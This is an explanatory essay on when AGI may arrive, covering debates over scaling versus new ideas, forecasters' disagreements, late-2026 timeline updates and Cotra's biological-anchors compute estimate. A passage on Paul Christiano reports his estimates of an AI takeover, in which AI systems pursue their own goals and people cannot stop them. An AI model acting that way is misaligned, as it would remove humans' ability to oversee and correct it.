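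Silver was Sutton's doctoral student and led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until early 2026. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed investment in Europe to date. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues and was committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. AI companies already use reinforcement learning, but they apply it to models already trained on an enormous amount of human text. Silver wants to build intelligence through trial and error, with no human data to imitate.

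His best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned chess in 2017 by playing about 44 million games against itself and beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program, without studying any human games. But few jobs are as easy to score as chess, which has exact rules, an undisputed winner, and games that a computer can play in seconds.

Dwarkesh Patel later replied to Sutton that imitation and learning from experience are complementary. DeepMind's history partly supports Patel. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, started from human games, improved by playing against itself, and beat the world's best players, although AlphaZero was stronger without the human games. Sutton agrees that prior knowledge and learning needn't conflict in principle, but he thinks that in practice, researchers who are fond of human knowledge tend to neglect learning.

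### Marcus and Cao: symbols joined to networks

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks lack a reliable way to represent a rule that applies to every input. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he described a simple network that learned to copy binary numbers but was trained only on even ones, which end in 0. Given an odd number, it still wrote 0 as the last digit. An ordinary computer program would not make this mistake, because it stores the input in a variable and returns that variable, whatever its value. In his view, more training examples widen the range in which a network does well, but it remains unreliable outside that range. Marcus therefore wants to combine networks with symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates explicit concepts and rules.

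Today's language models can copy odd numbers. They can also write and run programs, and produce mathematical proofs that other software checks line by line. Marcus has claimed the last two abilities as a vindication, because they combine a network with a symbolic system. People who hold the loose version of the scaling view call the same thing tool use. Here the two sides disagree more about who deserves credit than about what AGI needs.

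Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, makes a stronger claim. He told Transformer that a language model is "a very, very dense net", and that more data and parameters tighten the mesh but always leave holes. He argues that people keep revising a graph of concepts and can add new ones, which may be how our ancestors arrived at numbers and entropy. A trained model's parameters are fixed, so in his view it can only recombine what it has stored. He wants to combine the model with a symbolic procedure that can extend the graph.

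His company's main public example doesn't settle the matter. An engineer asked the company's system to design a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it suggested a layered lattice of scales like a butterfly's wing. The article's author and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got designs that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades, so either system may have drawn on existing work.

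Sutton would regard much of this as repeating the error he described in "The Bitter Lesson". This disagreement matters when counting opinions, because although four groups say that scaling isn't enough, several of them would also say that the others' remedies won't work.

### Sutskever: the age of research

Sutskever's version of the argument matters because he did as much as anyone to establish scaling. Synced's *Is Ilya's New Model Coming?* (2026, in Chinese) summarises Sutskever's November 2025 interview with Patel. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought more data, parameters and compute would still bring progress, but probably not another leap like the earlier ones, so AI was returning to research, "just with big computers".

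Sutskever thinks the central problem is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Reinforcement learning on ever more problem sets produces models like the first student. Scaling up that training might therefore raise their test scores a lot without giving them whatever the second student has. Sutskever said he had ideas about what that was, but didn't feel free to discuss them.

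Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has raised more than $7 billion. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI and to increase its computing power by an order of magnitude. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) quotes Sutskever as saying, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". SSI had released no notable model or paper by then. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) and Synced reported that a first model might be close, though Synced relied on an investor's hint and some rumours. Sutskever clearly still wants scale, but he wants to apply it to a different idea, which outsiders can't judge until SSI publishes something.

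### Benson-Tilsen: many ideas, and no list of them

Each of these researchers proposes a missing ingredient. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks several are probably missing and that nobody knows what they all are. He argued this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written dialogue with his former colleague Abram Demski. Demski gave about a 60% chance of AGI by 2030. Benson-Tilsen thought the companies' current work had less than a 4% chance of producing it by then.

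Benson-Tilsen means more by AGI than most people do. His earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), defines it as something that can figure out how to figure things out, and so change the world as much as humanity has. An AI could do most office work without meeting that standard.

Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs a number of algorithmic ideas, comparable to gradient descent or search. Evolution found the ones behind human minds by testing a vast range of designs over a very long time on how well the resulting creatures learned and acted. People have discovered only a few, and a computer doesn't contain them by default. So before looking at any evidence, we should assume that we lack some of them. In his view, the success of language models is weak evidence that we have them all, because the models succeed mainly on tasks that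 are well represented in their training data. They also need far more examples than people do, and a person who knew everything they know could do much more with it.

He adds that a machine's fluent conversation is a reason to think both that the machine is more intelligent than expected and that conversation takes less intelligence than expected. In his view, people who are impressed by language models have missed the second point.

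The opening claim is plausible, and even supporters of scaling can accept it, since the transformer was itself an idea. The appeal to evolution is weaker. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than intelligence, and it could not copy a good design from one lineage to another, so the length of its search is weak evidence of how many ideas are involved or how hard they are for engineers to find. People may not have to find them explicitly either, because training is also a search and may discover some of them inside the network. Benson-Tilsen replies that the training data doesn't show how people think, since mathematicians, for example, publish the finished proof and leave out the false starts. This was a good objection to pretraining, but it is less convincing against reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own false starts and learns to abandon them.

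His claim about the evidence has also lost ground since 2025. In the dialogue, Demski agreed that models did badly on new problems. When he asked one for a novel theorem, its proof usually contained a hidden basic error. In November 2026, though, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Benson-Tilsen could apply his lesson again and conclude that proving theorems needs less general intelligence than everyone thought. He might be right, but if he draws that kind of conclusion after every success, no achievement could show that the ideas are in place. Similarly, when supporters of the loose scaling view call every successful change incremental, they leave no way to show that new ideas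 were needed.

### Rising ceilings and whack-a-mole

Demski first argued that GPT-1 wrote like a primary-school pupil, GPT-4 like an undergraduate and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student, so it would be odd if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it wouldn't be odd, since the models learn from human writing. Demski conceded the point and offered a better argument.

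Demski said that a model that only imitates text can be no better than the text people can supply, but that companies have raised this limit twice. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, also learned from human ratings of its answers. That raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, since it is easier to judge an answer than to write one. The reasoning models of 2024 learned from problems that a program can mark, so those problems no longer needed a human judge. Demski expected further changes of this size. A future method might let models work out everything that follows from existing human knowledge, which would be a very high limit even without the kind of creativity Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

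Mateusz, who had attended an earlier live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, raised a whack-a-mole objection. Benson-Tilsen can name a shortcoming and Demski can suggest a fix, but after enough rounds Demski ought to expect shortcomings that nobody has named yet. Someone confident that AGI is coming soon would then need a general understanding of intelligence, not just individual fixes. People who worry about AI safety use the same argument against those who answer each danger separately.

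Demski replied that in safety, the first danger people miss may kill them, whereas a company whose training method fails can try again. Researchers can therefore keep fixing problems as they appear until none are left. They may not even have to fix them all themselves if AI becomes good enough at research to take over.

The point about retries is right, and it undermines the demand for a complete theory in advance. But it supports the prediction that AGI will arrive eventually better than it supports a 60% chance by 2030, because Demski doesn't know how many problems remain or how long each will take to solve. Retrying also works best when failures are easy to see. Companies are good at improving whatever a benchmark measures, but they may not notice a weakness that no benchmark tests.

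Benson-Tilsen doubts that more effort would help much. He has in mind ideas that most scientists never have, and that a genius might have a few times in a lifetime after a long struggle. He doesn't think automating the routine part of research would even double the rate at which people find them. Demski's reply depends on the missing ideas being more ordinary, and the changes that produced ChatGPT and the reasoning models were fairly ordinary. But people found those changes first, so they may not be typical of what is left.

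### Opinion in the companies and in the field

Not all heads of the leading companies think scaling alone will produce AGI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said that existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation". He put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer. In November 2026, his company's institute published Genewein's essay *What comes after AGI?*, which lists technological paradigm shifts alongside scaling, but as routes from AGI to superintelligence rather than to AGI itself.

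Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. In early 2026 he said, "I bet there is another new architecture to find", and expected the gain to be as large as the transformer's over the networks it replaced. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as an admission that scaling has failed. But Altman was betting only that a better architecture exists, which is compatible with believing that the present one would also get to AGI, more slowly or at greater cost. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures.

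The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published the most quoted survey on whether AGI needs new ideas in its March 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

This is a clear majority, but the question doesn't say whether reinforcement learning and tools count as scaling up or as something new, so a person who accepts the loose version of the scaling view could also have answered "unlikely". The respondents were also self-selected, and they answered before most of the progress in reasoning models. The result is best read as a widespread rejection of the strict version. It doesn't show when respondents expected AGI.

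### How long a missing idea might take

Even if AGI needs a breakthrough, it doesn't follow that AGI is a long way off, though people often make that inference. The transformer appeared in 2017, less than three years after researchers introduced the attention mechanism it depends on. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, also less than three years after researchers showed that language models do better when they write out their steps.

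People who think new ideas are needed give a wide range of dates for AGI. Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn like a person might take five to 20 years. According to Sarma and colleagues, LeCun wrote in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Sarma and colleagues also find that others in this camp expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s if the missing pieces are modest, and in the 2050s or later if AI needs a more radical departure from current methods. Benson-Tilsen's median estimate in 2023 was about 2075, though he noted that the remaining insights could be only a couple of decades away.

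Much of the spread depends on how many ideas are missing. Suppose they have to be found one after another, at random, at an average rate of one every three years. The chance of finding all of them within five years is 81% if one is missing, 50% if two are missing, and 3% if five are missing. Benson-Tilsen suggested a model of this kind in his 2023 essay, but he would reject the rate of one every three years, because he doesn't think the ideas behind ChatGPT and the reasoning models were deep enough to count. At one idea every 15 years, the chance of finding a single missing idea within five years is 28%.

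An idea also takes time to have an effect. GPT-3 came three years after the transformer, and ChatGPT came two and a half years after that. The delay may be shorter next time, because companies already own the computers they would use to test a new design at scale.

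## The case against confidence in either direction

The case for scaling and the case for new ideas both have large gaps, and the philosopher Toby Ord thinks most people should stop trying to decide which is right. In "Broad Timelines" (2026), he argues that a forecast of transformative AI should spread its probability over many years or decades rather than favor a short or long timeline.

A forecast can be moderate without being broad. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, give or take three years, is in the middle of the field but very confident. Ord's forecast is broad, giving transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years and a 10% chance of taking more than a century.

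### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers call people who are equally capable and well informed epistemic peers. When two peers disagree about a fact, neither has much reason to assume that the other made the mistake. Ord argues that to hold a narrow forecast about AI, you have to think it very unlikely that the experts who disagree with you see things more clearly, yet among peers this happens half the time. The experts also come from different fields and rely on evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge.

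Forecasters disagree by decades. In 2025, when Amodei thought powerful AI would almost certainly arrive by 2030, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance that Anthropic's prediction would come true at about 6%. Even one person's estimate can vary. In a dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski said his median for superintelligence was decades away when he had been talking to Benson-Tilsen, and much closer when he had been talking to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for early forecasts.

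More discussion doesn't always bring forecasts closer together. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He and his colleague Eli Lifland use the same evidence and mathematical model. After the group published its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) in August, a reader pointed out that the two men's forecasts had not converged, even though Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

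### Forecasters are less certain than they sound

Ord also argues that many of the experts have broad distributions themselves. He quotes a forecast by Kokotajlo for AI that can equal or beat the best human experts at almost any kind of mental work. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he left at least a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050.

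Ord divides this forecast into US presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance of arrival in the term ending in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13in the one after that, and 24% later than that. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

Ord imagines a policymaker who finally understands Kokotajlo's forecast and replies that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this reply understates how informative the forecast is but is a much better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

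In the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Their post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* had to correct news coverage of their later forecasts. Ord worries that when a named year passes without incident, the public will dismiss everyone who mentioned it.

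The table below collects published forecasts. Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil answered the same question in 2023. Cotra's earlier forecast comes from a 2020 report that *Biological Anchors* summarises. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions, and its figures come from *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard that compares several forecasts. The researchers are respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey. The last row, from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), is a November 2026 forecast that assumes nobody deliberately slows AI down.

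| Forecaster | Made in | What the AI can do | Early date | Median | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transform the world ("transformative AI") | 10% by 2031 | 2052 | almost 80% by 2100 |
| Kokotajlo | 2023 | Replace 99% of current fully remote jobs | | 2027 | |
| Cotra | 2023 | Same | | about 2036 | |
| Erdil | 2023 | Same | | about 2063 | |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027 | 2047 | |
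| AI researchers | 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2037 | 2116 | |
| Erdil | 2025 | All remote work | | 2045 | |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | A set of tests that includes robotics | 25% by 2029 | 2033 | |
| Kokotajlo | 2026 | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% by 2027 | 2030 | 90% some time after 2050 |
| Ord | 2026 | Take over the world if misaligned, and double the rate of scientific and technological progress | 10% by about 2029 | 2038 | 90% by about 2126 |
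| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Same as Kokotajlo, 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | | |

Different definitions explain some of the spread in forecasts, but the three forecasters who answered the same question in 2023 gave medians that spanned 36 years. Ord points out that their distributions still had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a lot. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier.

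Forecasts also change quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that the researchers' median date for AI to do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and their median for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 the next April, 2033 in July and 2035 by November. A forecaster whose best guess moves by four years in seven months should probably give a range wider than four years.

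### The forecasts of late 2026

In August 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project were somewhat more confident. They had estimated when companies would have an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. Three methods, based on the length of the tasks AI could complete, how much it sped up programmers, and company revenue, gave similar dates.

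Brendan Halstead and Lifland adjusted their model's forecasts to allow for errors they had not thought of. Halstead considered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 too confident and reduced it to 60%. Lifland also moved his forecast later than the model's, because the forecasts from the group's previous model had turned out to be too early.

The next surprise was in the opposite direction. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

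All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 still range from 35% to 65%.

Other forecasters revised their estimates less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if companies had nothing close to one by the end of 2028, even without slowing down. He also criticises forecasters for reacting strongly to one report when they could have learned much of the same information months earlier from what the companies were saying.

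The most alarming forecast came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened a series of lectures in Toronto that month by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He explained that this meant AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the passage at length.

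Christiano also estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 10% in the coming year (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% over three years if the companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes (2026), *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). He told Dwarkesh Patel that on the current trajectory there was a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*).

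These probabilities are high, but they aren't confident predictions of a date. A one in three chance of a takeover within a year leaves a two in three chance that it happens later or never. Häggström (2026) notes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Christiano stresses how uncertain the timing is. A takeover is also a different event from AGI, and it could come later, or not at all if people keep control.

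Events between August and November support Ord in one respect. A group that forecasts AI full-time, uses a detailed model and regularly checks its own work gave very little probability to something that happened within three months. Other groups have no obvious reason to expect to do better. METR's estimate, which drove the change, is also rough, since METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold.

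It also shows a risk in broadening forecasts. Halstead and Lifland allowed for the unknown by moving dates later, as if everything they had overlooked would cause a delay. A forecast that is broad for the right reasons also leaves enough room for early dates. Ord's median of 2038 predates the November evidence, and uncertainty isn't a reason to leave it unchanged.

### Known speed, unknown distance

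Even if experts agreed, there would be reason for doubt. Companies can measure today's effective compute and its growth reasonably well, but they can't predict when it will be enough for AGI because nobody knows how much AGI requires.

The AI Futures Project's original model for forecasting an automated coder relied on time horizon, the length of tasks an AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. But the forecasters did not know how long a time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now give more weight to how much AI speeds up programming, because they have a better idea of how large that speed-up would have to be.

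Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made programmers twice as fast and that the excess over normal speed was doubling every five months. He also estimated that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up, so the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the excess doubles every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest after one correction, it takes 15 months. If it doubles every five months but AI currently makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range METR found in a study, it takes 33 months.

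Reasonable inputs give dates a year and a half apart even for a fairly well-defined kind of AI. AGI covers much more than programming, and nobody has an equivalent of the twentyfold target for it.

This argument is as much a reason not to rule out AGI soon as it is a reason to expect AGI late, though some people draw only the second conclusion. If nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, the amount could be a thousand times today's level or only slightly above it. Anyone who gives AGI almost no chance in the next five years is claiming to know that the amount is well above today's level.

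### The record of past predictions

Experts tend to predict well when they face similar problems many times and soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this practice and feedback, but nobody can get it for the arrival of AGI, which has never happened. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gave this as one reason to distrust AGI forecasts in "How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To" (2012), and then examined how accurate past forecasts had been.

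"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, dating back to the 1950s. The experts contradicted each other, and their predictions closely resembled those of non-experts. Recent predictions also looked much like the old ones that had already failed. People most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction. In one well-known failed prediction, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

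This is useful evidence against taking anyone's date on authority, but the dataset is very small, with 95 predictions over six decades. Many of the predicted dates had not yet passed in 2012. The people who made the predictions had also chosen to speak publicly, so the sample probably favours striking claims.

A more basic problem is that until AGI arrives, the record can only contain failed predictions that were too early, even if most forecasts turn out to be too late. A prediction that AGI would come by 1985 has already failed, but a prediction that it will take until 2100 can't fail unless somebody builds AGI before then. People who cite the record as proof that short timelines are always wrong overlook this.

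Predictions of smaller advances don't have this problem, and they have been wrong in both directions. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one participant notes that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 did not expect AI to do simple Python programming until 2025, although it could probably do so already. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found the opposite error in their own scenario. The progress they could measure had gone at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By their reading of METR's estimate, though, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario by November.

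Accurate short-term predictions don't establish when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster progress on benchmarks. But Lifland and Erdil differ mainly over how well benchmark scores predict performance on real work, so both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still be decades apart on AGI.

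The end of 2027 will be a better test, though AGI's arrival by then would be stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by that date and another gives it 10%. Its arrival would favor the first forecaster by a factor of five, while its absence would favor the second by a factor of only 1.8 (90% against 50%). One year without AGI should therefore reduce trust in forecasts of early arrival only modestly, although several in a row would reduce it more.

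### How broad is broad enough?

Disagreement alone doesn't determine how broad a forecast should be. If one expert's best guess for AGI is 2030 and another's is 2050, each with a standard deviation of five years, two standard ways of combining their forecasts give very different results.

One way to combine the forecasts is to treat them like readings from two thermometers, each with its own random error. Averaging cancels some of the error, so the combined forecast is 2040 with a standard deviation of only about 3.5 years. That is more certain than either expert was, even though they disagree. The other way is to assume that one expert is right, without knowing which, and give each forecast half the weight. The average is still 2040, but the standard deviation is about 11 years.

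Ord prefers the second method and suggests a simple mixture of Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's forecasts as a decent starting point. This method suits the AGI debate better because the experts disagree about how the world works. If scaling is enough, the expert with the early forecast is probably about right, and if several deep ideas are missing, the one with the late forecast is. The thermometer method would put the most probability on 2040, a date each expert considers very unlikely.

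But the quality of a mixture depends on which experts it includes. If it includes only people who forecast AI for a living, most of the probability falls within the next decade or two. If all the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey count equally, a lot of it falls after 2050. Ord's principle applies to peers, but it has no test for who counts as one. Someone might reasonably give less weight to academics who last answered in 2023, or to executives who raise money on the promise of AGI.

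Disagreements between peers also don't have to last. If one peer has seen evidence that the others haven't, the others should move towards that person's view. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data provided evidence of this kind, and most of the forecasters who discussed it publicly moved in the same direction. A forecaster who kept exactly the same range after such a report would be ignoring evidence.

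New evidence doesn't always narrow a forecast, though. The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should, on average, reduce its uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive, but that the uncertainty could easily increase. If AI seems closer, the remaining probability falls within a few years, but if it seems further away, the probability spreads over decades in which computing power and the number of researchers may grow more slowly.

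### Uncertainty as an excuse

In "MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" (2023), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, the writer Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described a common misuse of humility, which is to reason that because nobody can predict how AI will turn out, it will be fine. Alexander compares this to astronomers spotting a huge alien spaceship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what the aliens wanted, but few people would find that reassuring.

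Alexander argues that someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question should give it a probability near 50%, so a person who puts the danger near zero needs a reason. Cowen also argues that standing still isn't safe. This is a serious point, but it depends on comparing the dangers, and an appeal to uncertainty doesn't provide that comparison.

Ord warns of two versions of this mistake in government. In one, a minister who hears that AGI could take between three years and a century may pick whichever date is most convenient, because the experts can't rule it out. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. In the other, the government waits until the experts agree. Ord thinks they probably won't agree until AI is transforming the world, when it will be too late for anything except hasty and blunt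 measures.

Christiano avoids both mistakes. He says he doesn't know when superintelligence will come, but he still wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

### What to do with a broad forecast

Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society prepare more for transformative AI arriving soon, because that is when the world will be least ready. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk pay so much attention to the next few years that they may be betting on an early arrival, when they should only be insuring against it.

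If advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2035, the US will have held two more presidential elections by then, other companies may lead, and China may have built a strong chip industry of its own. Ord concludes that people should be wary of plans that depend on who is in power now, and of statements that would make them look foolish if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

They should also not give up on slow projects, such as starting a research field, training students or writing a book. A book takes about five years from first plan to real influence. Ord once thought it was too late to write another one, but now thinks he overestimated the problem. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half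 the time after allowing for AI.

One commenter on Ord's essay accepts that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people should still work on short timelines, where their work will make more difference. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have prepared and the danger will be greater. A world that resembles the present one is also easier to plan for, and work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

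Ord accepts part of this, since he agrees that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. The rest of the disagreement is partly about probabilities. Ord gives a 20% chance that AI comes within five years. At that probability, to be the better choice, work that helps only if AI comes early must be more than four times as valuable, when it helps, as work that helps only if AI comes late. The commenter gives a 50% chance to the full automation of AI research within five years. At 50%, the early work only has to be more valuable than the late work. So two people can agree on how valuable each kind of work would be and still choose different careers.

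For projects that grow, a few extra years can also be worth more than the commenter's argument suggests. Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009. It would have looked like a poor investment after three years, but it now has more than 10,000 members.

Governments can prepare for several futures at once. Sarma and colleagues recommend that they treat AGI forecasts the way defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. Planners ask whether the war is plausible, how serious it would be and whether anyone is ready for it, then prepare a response without first agreeing on how likely the war is.

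Sarma and colleagues want governments to change their plans in response to specific developments rather than a date. One would be AI completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks. Another would be AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, officials would have to revisit any plan that assumed AGI was a long way off. Other policies should depend on other evidence. Worker retraining programmes, for example, should respond to job losses. Research funding should continue whatever people believe about when AGI will arrive.

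They also want conditional forecasts. An official who hears that something has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. A forecast of how an export ban or a new investment would shift the date is more useful.

This approach works only if officials notice the trigger in time. The companies know best how much of their research AI is doing, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives them reasons not to share that information. Yearly reviews would also be too slow if AGI arrives in the late 2020s. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a government could learn that AI does half of AI research only months before it does all of it. Governments would therefore have to prepare their responses before the trigger, and also prepare for it never coming. Mowshowitz similarly argues that anyone's plan must not need more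 time than 2027 allows, and must not fail if nothing decisive happens that year.

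## Estimates of the compute needed, and how the best-known one fared

Forecasts could be narrower if we knew how much compute AGI takes. Nobody can measure this for a machine that doesn't exist, but researchers can estimate it from the human brain, which thinks with a finite amount of computation, and from how much compute existing networks needed as they grew.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) combined the two in the best-known estimate. Ajeya Cotra wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, after discussions with two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. TAI stands for transformative AI, which here means a model that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs from AGI, but Cotra thought a model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently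 as a person to be transformative.

### How much the brain computes

Cotra's figure for the brain came from a colleague's report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does. This is a processing speed, not the total compute needed for training.

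His main method counts the signals that cross the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a signal crosses each one between once every ten seconds and twice a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes around 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Carlsmith checked this range in other ways. He took the compute that machines use to partly imitate regions such as the visual cortex and scaled it up to the whole brain. He also calculated an upper limit from physics, since erasing information always takes some energy and the brain has a limited supply. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He is a philosopher by training, and he stresses that neuroscientists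 have no consensus on the question.

In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so ten would have matched his central figure. But someone would still have had to create the software, and training a network takes far more compute than running it.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra estimated training compute as the product of three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × D

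F is the number of FLOP the model uses per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. D is the number of training examples. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience in each example. More exactly, it is how much experience the trainer needs to see to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

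She set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times the central figure for the brain, because engineers' designs are probably less efficient than nature's. A network of the usual kind running at that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. From earlier networks, she estimated that a model with P parameters needs about 1,700 × P^0.8 examples, or 6.5 × 10¹⁴ for this one.

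She was least sure about H. A model learning to answer customer service calls can get useful feedback within seconds or minutes. A model that has to learn new professions as efficiently as a person may need training episodes lasting months or years, because evolution selected animals for how well they learned over whole lifetimes. Cotra therefore used three variants of this neural network anchor, with typical horizons of 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. For the nine-hour variant, the product is 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Her published median is several times lower, at 3 × 10³⁴, presumably because she gave each input a range of values.

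The lifetime anchor is simpler. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does 10²⁴ FLOP in the billion seconds (about 32 years) it takes a baby to become a productive adult. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand because machines learn much less efficiently than people. For example, GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and DeepMind's AlphaStar played the computer game StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes.

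For the genome anchor, she kept the brain's speed and a horizon of several years but reduced the number of parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched through compact genomes that build brains rather than through every possible arrangement of synapses. Perhaps engineers can do the same, though she doubted that they could do it soon.

The evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with about as much computing power as a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), over 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

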